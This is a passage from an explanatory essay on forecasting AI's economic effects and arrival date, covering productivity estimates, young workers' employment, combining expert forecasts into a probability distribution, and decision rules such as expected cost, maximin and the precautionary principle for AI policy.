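The J-curve is an unsatisfying reply to sceptics because it fits almost any data. If productivity grows slowly while firms adopt AI, they are investing, and if it then grows fast, the investment is paying off. Brynjolfsson now says that the US is moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". Someone who thinks AI is a disappointment would also predict slow growth, so slow growth doesn't favour either view. The wager partly makes up for this because it commits Brynjolfsson to a number and a date.

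### A formula with a tenfold range

Other economists work from the bottom up, by asking which tasks AI can do and how much money it saves. Daron Acemoglu of MIT did this in 2024, using a formula that multiplies four numbers to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs combined. He found a very small gain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and found a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers they put into the formula.

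| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu's inputs are hard to defend as a forecast for the 2030s, because they reflect the share of tasks that AI could affect when he wrote, and that share should rise as AI improves. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Still, even the higher estimate is less than 0.7 percentage points a year, so a forecaster who expects explosive growth has to assume that AI will do far more than these inputs imply.

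In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI could affect the economy. In their "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

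In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI's diffusion, its spread into use, will be slow. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. Adoption is slow partly because people have to learn new habits and the law has to settle who is responsible for mistakes. Where errors can kill, as in medicine, firms and regulators will rightly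 insist on going slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience to AI's harms over strict controls on the technology.

McAfee replies that generative AI will spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. Both sides can cite Carollo and colleagues, who find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, even though the firm works much as it did before.

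The argument from slow diffusion is strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for the AI companies, whose staff understand the technology, have early access to it and can change their own procedures in a week. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, the speedup began while most American firms were hardly using AI. Criminals can also use a model for hacking before hospitals or insurers adopt it.

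### Young workers

If the forecast of unequal gains is right, some groups of workers should be losing out before the averages change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such groups in monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the US. They compared occupations by how exposed they are to AI, and controlled for shocks to each firm so that they would not mistake a company's general troubles for an effect of AI.

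Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Firms adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employed, and much less by changing pay. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the decline at 13%. The latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, puts it at 19%.

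Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that gives a reason to doubt that it is. They found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines had no clear link to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the firms that used it should have cut more of them. Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, but then the decline would reflect employers' expectations and be very little evidence of what AI can do.

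The timing also makes it harder to attribute the effects on hiring to AI. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects in the US and the UK beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November that year.

Two studies from September 2026 can both be right about new graduates, though they seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they count people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Their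 main comparisons cover all recent graduates, so job losses in a few subjects would hardly change the average. Unemployment rates also miss moves into lower-paid work. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, but the lower pay would show up in the Census Bureau's earnings figures.

The national figures show no collapse in employment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, but unemployment was 4.2%. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes an interview in which Brynjolfsson saw "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and expected unemployment to look unremarkable in 2030.

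According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 with no increase in hours worked, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's theory of bounty and spread would predict this. But quarterly figures are volatile, and over the whole year productivity grew by a more ordinary 2.4%. Factors other than AI can also lower workers' share.

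### Experts disagree about the economics

Karger and colleagues tried to find out whether economists expect modest effects because they doubt that AI will improve much. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the US economy, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability.

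On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance. All the groups still expected GDP to grow about 2.5% a year until 2030, only slightly above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29 and 3.5% in 2045–49. The people who work on AI expected 5.3% in the later period. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

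Most of the reasons the economists gave were about delay and obstacles, such as slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Delay explains the first figure better than the second, because by 2045 machines in the rapid scenario would have been better than people at most tasks for about fifteen years. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth at that point must think either that adoption takes much longer than fifteen years or that something else holds the economy back.

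The researchers then traced the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario, 16% from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

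This finding arises partly because the economists expect AI to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress raises growth by only about one percentage point, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by roughly a tenth of a point, so their disagreement about AI progress barely affects their growth forecasts. If they believed that growth would reach 15%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the same move would change expected growth by about 1.7 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect such growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

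The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and the researchers concede that displaying historical data prominently on the forecasting screen may have pulled answers towards the past. But the result limits what better AI forecasts can do, because even if everyone agreed on the date of AGI, these economists would still disagree about almost everything that happens to the economy afterwards.

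### Which policies can wait for the data

Economic data lag behind AI's capabilities because AI must spread before it can affect the economy, and economists then need years to separate its effect from ordinary fluctuations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a project that tracks employment in exposed occupations, is motivated by the concern that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of its economic consequences. The statistics are also revised after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised the estimate to 4.9% a month later.

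Suppose AI starts to add one percentage point to annual productivity growth in January 2027. Five-year productivity forecasts are off by about that much anyway, so economists could still be arguing about the cause at the end of 2031. If they then persuaded a government to pass a law with a four-year lead time, it would take effect at the end of 2035. During the five years of argument alone, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double eight times, even on the slower of METR's trends.

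For some policies this delay is acceptable. The right amount of permanent income support depends on how much income and employment workers lose, and the labour share and the participation rate will show that, though slowly. Syverson notes that past technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and that the economy easily absorbed the effects on employment. He thinks an increase of 5 to 10 points might be too fast for the economy to absorb. A universal basic income suited to that larger increase could be an expensive mistake if productivity growth rises only as much as it did in the past. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also expected a universal basic income to reduce labour force participation. Only 37% supported it, while 72% supported retraining for workers in industries at high risk of automation.

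The preparations can't wait in the same way, because support for displaced workers takes years to set up. There is also a case for acting early to help people starting their careers, because some harm already seems visible. Brynjolfsson expects no jobs apocalypse but still wants governments to act now. He warns that companies that don't hire beginners will lack experienced staff later. The counterargument is that the Danish evidence leaves the cause in doubt. It therefore makes sense to start with measures such as training, which would help young workers whatever is reducing their chances, and to delay those that assume AI is to blame.

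Rules on dangerous capabilities should depend on tests of what AI can do, not on economic data. A model that can break into computer networks, or automate research inside one company, may have no visible effect on GDP until well after it has done harm. Suppose a rule takes four years to put in place and has to be ready when AI can do software tasks that take a person a month. On METR's trends, policymakers needed to decide on that rule in 2024 or 2025, when economists could not confidently attribute anything in the productivity statistics to AI.

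## Combining forecasts into one probability distribution

Surveys, trends and economic models give dates that are decades apart, but a planner has to choose one policy. It is better to combine the forecasts into one probability distribution than to settle on a single year. The distribution gives the chance that advanced AI will have arrived by each date.

### Why one year misleads

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord explains the problem with summarizing a forecast as a single year. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, made before the AI Futures Project's November revision, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was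 2030. His 80% range, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Planners could reasonably quote this forecast as 2027, 2028 or 2030.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have an early peak and a long tail, partly because errors about the speed of progress do not cancel out. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at today's pace. Doubling the pace would bring the date forward by five years, but halving it would push the date back by ten. Limits on chip supply may also lengthen the tail. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin points out that AI companies have grown partly by taking chips and memory from other uses, such as phones and games. By 2030 they will be using a huge fraction of the world's production and will have much less left to take. If advanced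 AI has not arrived by then, progress may well slow.

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. If a rule takes four years to put in place, it must be decided on by 2034 to work by the median date, and had to be decided on by 2025 to work by 2029, the 10% date. A planner who prepares only for 2038 will miss the 2025 deadline and has an even chance of being too late.

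Ord thinks that forecasting a single year also creates disagreements where there are none. For example, if one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both statements are true on Ord's distribution.

### A mixture of three forecasters

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord writes that mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

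The table combines the forecasts of three invented forecasters of transformative AI. With equal weights, the mixture's chance of arrival by each date is the average of the three forecasters' chances, so the chance by the end of 2028 is (60 + 20 + 5)/3, or about 28%.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 50% | 75% |
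| Third forecaster | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| **Mixture, equal weights** | **28%** | **48%** | **68%** |
| Mixture, 60% weight on the first | 41% | 61% | 77% |
| Mixture, 60% weight on the second | 25% | 49% | 71% |
| Mixture, 60% weight on the third | 19% | 35% | 57% |

Each of the last three rows gives one forecaster 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. If the probability rises evenly between the dates shown, the equal-weight mixture has its median in 2033. The median moves to 2030 when the first forecaster gets 60%, and to 2038 when the third does. The weights are a matter of judgement, which is one reason some people doubt that such probabilities should guide policy.

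Changing the weights on the forecasters shifts the median more easily than it rules out a very early or very late arrival. A planner who gives the first forecaster a weight of only 20% must still accept at least a 12% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 (0.2 × 60%), whatever the other two forecast. A 20% weight on the third forecaster likewise leaves at least a 12% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2040. To dismiss either possibility, the planner has to be nearly certain that the forecaster who considers it likely is wrong.

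Averaging forecasters' dates instead of their probabilities would hide their disagreement. If one forecaster is sure that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2050, the average date is 2040, which both rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of each year, and a planner can prepare for both.

The mixture makes sense only if everyone is forecasting the same event. Ord's definition is weak here, because AI might double the rate of progress years before it could take over the world, or years after. A more precise milestone, such as the date when AI can replace 99% of remote jobs, may instead depend on a last few jobs that have nothing to do with the danger.

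### From disagreement to a broad distribution

Ord's central claim is that lasting disagreement among experts should make everyone's forecast broad. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that the well-informed people who disagree are right. But if those people are equally good judges, they will be closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no single person is well placed to assess all their reasons. Many of them have broad forecasts themselves, as Kokotajlo did.

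Statistical results on averaging forecasts support Ord only under certain conditions. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that averaging tends to make the combined forecast more spread out, and that an average of differing calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if every forecaster is realistic about their uncertainty, the average is underconfident, increasingly so as they disagree more.

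Averaging opinions throws away some of the evidence behind them. Suppose two doctors start with even odds on a diagnosis, and each runs an independent test that raises the chance to 80%, or odds of four to one. The average of their opinions is still 80%, but combining the two test results would give odds of sixteen to one, or 94%.

Gneiting and Ranjan treat pooling the evidence as the ideal. They quote earlier researchers who thought this would almost never be possible, partly because of company confidentiality. AI forecasting has the same problem, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

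AI forecasters have probably been too confident. Kokotajlo's model had given almost no probability to the acceleration that METR's report implied. Todd scored five of his forecasts on the LEAP panel, and two of the outcomes fell outside his ranges. Ord's advice would make the combined range too wide if forecasters were realistic about their uncertainty. When they are overconfident, though, the extra spread from averaging is a useful correction, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why averaging has worked well in practice.

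Averaging forecasts can't correct an error they all share. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that forecasters often have similar training, models and information, so their errors go in the same direction. Most groups have recently underestimated AI progress, and if their forecast dates are all too late, the average will be too.

### Who should get more weight

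Equal weights are wrong when one group has better evidence or a better record. The METR staff who saw Anthropic's redacted data have evidence that other forecasters lack, so the argument for equal weights, which assumes equally good judges, doesn't fully apply to them. Records differ too, since superforecasters have recently underestimated progress more than AI experts have. If a planner decided the evidence favoured the first invented forecaster and raised that forecaster's weight to 60%, the combined chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would rise from 28% to 41%.

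There is a good case for keeping such adjustments modest. Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average beats more sophisticated weighting. *Forecast combinations* discusses this result as the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that estimating weights from past performance adds errors that can outweigh the benefit. This problem should be worse for AI, where track records are short. However, leaving out clearly poor forecasters does tend to help.

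A planner also has to decide what counts as one forecaster. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead work on the same model and use much of the same data, so treating them as three independent experts would count one line of evidence three times. A better method would be to give each line of evidence a weight and divide that weight among the people who rely on it.

Ord's March 2026 essay used Kokotajlo as an example to show that even people known for short timelines have broad forecasts. At that time, Kokotajlo's distribution put the chance of AI matching top experts by the end of 2027 between 10% and 27%. In November he and his co-authors put it at 35–65%, which makes Ord's example weaker.

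Experts still disagree. In July, Wiblin described views ranging from those of people who thought superintelligence might arrive in 2028 to those of people who thought it was 15 to 25 years away. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, but not far below, and worried that some people were overreacting. A mixture made today should therefore give earlier dates than one made in March, but it should still include the forecasters who expect a long wait.

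### Should most preparation assume an early arrival?

Some of Ord's critics accept a broad distribution but still want most people to prepare for AI to arrive early. They argue that work counts for more if AI arrives soon, because few people have prepared and the risk is higher. Plans for the next two years can also rely on today's companies and politicians still being there. Work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while a slow project may be useless if AI comes early.

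The size of this advantage greatly affects how much of a piece of work's expected value comes from early arrival. The equal-weight mixture gives a 28% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2028. If the work does equal good whenever AI arrives, those early cases account for 28% of its expected value. If it does three times as much good in the early cases, they account for 54%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate the advantage of focusing on early arrival and finds that it depends on the type of work. The note compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people time to build up money, staff and understanding. It also gives governments longer to respond, which lowers the risk that a few people will seize extreme power. For reasons like these, Forethought estimates that a future without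 an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. On that estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. Funders are less likely to pass it, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For problems other than takeover, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought favours planning for arrival in ten years or more. It has limited confidence in these rough estimates, but they show why devoting most effort to early arrival may be good advice for a safety researcher but poor advice for a foundation.

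Ord agrees that work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and urges governments to do more to hedge against an early arrival. But he worries that people who already specialise in AI risk may have gone too far, and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training new staff. He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

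The invented mixture is less favourable to slow projects. A five-year project that starts at the end of 2026 has about a 43% chance of finishing too late, which reduces its expected value to 57% of what it would be if it were certain to finish in time. If it would do twice as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice (2 × 0.57 = 1.14). With 60% of the weight on the first forecaster, the 57% drops to 44% and the quick project is better (2 × 0.44 = 0.88), even before counting any extra value of work in cases where advanced AI arrives early. A five-year project that would do five times as much good as the quick one is better under both sets of weights.

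Ord recommends a mixed portfolio. A government can pay for emergency plans and also train inspectors who will not be ready for years, while each person specialises in one or the other. Work for a late arrival should rely less on present conditions, because by 2035 different companies may lead the field and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Mowshowitz, who expects AI much sooner than Ord does, similarly considers a plan bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

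### What policy the forecast assumes

When AI arrives depends partly on what governments and companies do about it, so forecasters should state the policy they assume. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast for 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is consistent with their call for a pause, because they are forecasting what they expect without one.

The three invented forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of one, and it would lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 from 48% to 20%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 48% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 40%.

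Which figure to use depends on who is deciding. A hospital that wants to protect its computers can't influence whether a slowdown happens, so it should use 40%. A government that is considering a slowdown should compare the 48% probability without one to the 20% probability with one. The 40% figure already includes the chance that the government will choose a slowdown, so a government that relied on it might conclude that none was necessary.

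Forecasters who don't state which policies they assume can seem to disagree about AI when they disagree about politics. If one expert assumes that companies will go as fast as they can and another expects strict regulation, they may give very different dates even though they agree completely about the technology. The average of their answers would be hard to interpret, so the planner should first ask both for a forecast under the same policy.

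A stated condition can become an excuse if it is too vague. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and a few companies have delayed their releases by some months, people will argue about whether that was a "substantial" slowdown. Forecasters can prevent this by specifying beforehand how long a delay must be, and how many companies it must affect, to count.

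## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are unreliable

The mixture of three invented forecasters gives a 28% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2028, but that figure depends on a judgement about how to weight them. A government therefore has to choose both a forecast and a decision rule, which is a method for choosing between policies when their results depend on something unknown. Only some of these rules need a probability.

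### One table, different choices

The table shows hypothetical losses under three policies. "Early" means that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, and "late" means after that or never. A government that waits does nothing until the danger is plain. One that prepares pays for testing facilities, technical staff and emergency plans. One that imposes strict rules limits what companies may build and release. The table is based on the assumption that emergency powers could bring these rules into force within months, since a law that took four years to take effect would miss an early arrival. Each loss combines the harm from AI, the expense of the policy and the benefits it blocks, in arbitrary units.

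| Policy | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 5 |
| Strict rules now | 15 | 30 |

The usual method is to choose the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of its costs with and without early arrival, weighted by their probabilities. At a 28% chance of early arrival, the expected cost of preparing is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 5, or about 15, compared with 28 for waiting and about 26 for strict rules, so the government should prepare. More generally, if *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected costs are 100*p* for waiting, 5 + 35*p* for preparing and 30 − 15*p* for strict rules. Waiting has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 7.7%, preparing when it is between 7.7% and 50%, and strict rules when it is above 50%.

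Under a second rule, which economists call maximin, the government ignores probabilities and chooses the policy with the least bad worst case. The worst-case loss is 100 for waiting, 40 for preparing and 30 for strict rules, so the government adopts strict rules. It would do the same even if the chance of early arrival were one in a million.

A third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the best policy would have cost in the same circumstances. If AI arrives early, waiting costs 100 and the best policy costs 15, so waiting has a regret of 85. The largest regret is 25 for preparing and 30 for strict rules, so the government prepares. An odd weakness of this rule is that removing a policy the government would not have chosen can change how the others rank, even though their costs stay the same. If parliament rules out waiting, the lowest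 available cost for a late arrival rises from 0 to 5. The largest regret for strict rules then falls to 25, which ties with preparing.

A government could also treat early and late arrival as equally likely because it has no reason to favour either. Preparing and strict rules then tie at 22.5. But if the government splits "late" into "2029 to 2040" and "after 2040" and gives each of the three periods a one-third chance, preparing wins 17 to 25. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this approach "essentially arbitrary", and the result here does depend on how the government divides the dates.

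### How accurate the probability has to be

A government that minimised expected cost would adopt strict rules if it believed the first invented forecaster (60% chance of early arrival), prepare if it believed the second (20%) and wait if it believed the third (5%). Their disagreement matters much less if the government combines the forecasts, because the unequal weightings moved the chance of early arrival only between 19% and 41%, and preparing has the lowest expected cost throughout that range.

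The government therefore needs to know only that the figure is between 8% and 50%, not whether it is 28%. Sunstein calls this partial knowledge bounded uncertainty, and suggests that regulators respond with break-even analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without assigning probabilities within that range. The method fails when the range includes a break-even point. Someone who can say only that the chance of early arrival is between 5% and 60% can't use the method to choose a row of the table.

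Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where the probabilities are unreliable. Analysts begin with some candidate policies instead of a forecast. They test each policy against many different assumptions, usually with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Then they revise the policies to remove those weaknesses and test them again. They want a policy that does acceptably well under most assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them.

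Suppose a government decides that it can't tolerate a cost above 50. Waiting exceeds that limit if AI arrives early, while preparing and strict rules both stay within it. Analysts would then ask what could make preparation fail. They might find that it fails if inspectors take three years to train, in which case the government could borrow staff from elsewhere. However, somebody still has to judge which costs are tolerable and which assumptions are worth testing. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach and compare it to the work of military planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

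### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting without proof comes from environmental law. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures. Other versions go further. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harms. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Wingspread rule would bar companies from building a new system until they had shown it to be safe, which is stricter than anything in the table.

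Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every course of action creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. Banning a risky drug may leave patients to die of the disease it treats. Strict rules on AI might delay new medicines or weaken defences against hackers. Every policy in the table does harm in at least one column, so a principle that forbids any potentially harmful step forbids all three.

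Sunstein argues that people still find the strong principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the harm a new technology might do seems worse to them than missing out on its benefits. They also tend to fear new risks more than familiar ones that kill more people. A supporter of the principle could reply that it is meant to cover only harms from AI, but that would mean deciding in advance that the harms from regulation don't count.

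This objection largely doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which calls for cost-effective measures and so requires a government to weigh their costs. But that requirement also makes the wording much less decisive. It rules out lack of proof of the danger as an argument for waiting, and leaves open whether to prepare or adopt strict rules.

### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but defends attention to worst cases in some circumstances. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case "a terrible idea for regulatory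 policy" generally, but attractive under some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

Those conditions go back to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and would find the worst outcome of the alternatives unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In one you receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so anyone using the rule still needs a rough sense of probability to tell credible threats from fantasies.

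Sunstein considers several objections to the rule. One is that it is trivial when precaution costs almost nothing, since nobody would refuse to pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. In real disputes precaution is expensive, and removing the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. A society that follows the rule and faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also spend everything on the first few, and have nothing left for serious harms that it knows are 90% likely. Economists often object that the rule makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the probabilities and choose to ignore them.

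Gardiner's example of a suitable case was genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster's was nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the rule to AI, since intelligent people thought in both cases that the worst outcome was credible and the benefits were small enough to give up.

Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one policy has a much worse worst case than the other and choosing the safer policy loses little. The worst case for waiting is a loss of 100, compared with 40 for preparing, and preparing loses only 5 if AI arrives late. That is a good argument against waiting. The argument for choosing strict rules over preparing is weaker, because their worst case is only 10 units better and they lose 25 more if AI arrives late. Someone who accepts Sunstein's reasoning can therefore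 use the worst case to reject waiting without having to adopt strict rules, even though maximin applied mechanically recommends them.

He ends by supporting strong protective measures against possible catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This seems too relaxed after his warnings about the costs.

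### Catastrophic tails

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical argument for taking extreme outcomes more seriously. It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which covers very large and very unlikely events. If a disaster ten times as bad is always twenty times less likely, each step to a worse disaster adds half as much expected harm as the step before, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the total has no limit. A distribution has a "fat" tail when the probability of extreme events falls slowly as their size increases.

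In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) shows that fat tails arise when people learn about a risk from limited experience, because ordinary observations contain little information about extremes. He combines this with a standard measure of welfare, in which each further loss of consumption reduces welfare by more than the last, without limit. Society's expected loss can then be infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem and describes the theorem as a kind of "generalized precautionary principle".

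Weitzman had to put a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be to get a usable answer, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. In one of his examples, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. Measuring welfare as −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1, and scoring the catastrophe as −1,000 reproduces this figure. Expected welfare is 0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × (−1,000), or about −6. A society certain to have one-sixth of today's consumption would have the same welfare, so society should be willing to give up the other five-sixths to avoid the risk. If the catastrophe scores −100 instead, the figure falls from 83% to 33%, and no experiment can show which score is right.

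William Nordhaus, another climate economist, was Weitzman's main critic. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that Weitzman's measure of welfare would have the world spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a hit. He also tested whether economic disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem to hold, using ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The data include Liberia's fall of 89% during its wars, but he found that the tails were not fat enough unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

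That test is weak evidence about AI, since none of those countries lost control of a technology more capable than their people. Another of Nordhaus's points applies directly to AI. The theorem describes how bad the risk is but includes no policies, and a catastrophe should affect the choice only if some policy would make it less likely or less severe. Adding 100 to every figure in the table's early column would leave the choice the same. Multiplying those figures by 100 would give strict rules the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of early arrival was above 1%.

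The two economists ended up closer than the theorem suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Both also mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible nightmares, though his intuition was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to tails.

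### Acting on risks that nobody can quantify

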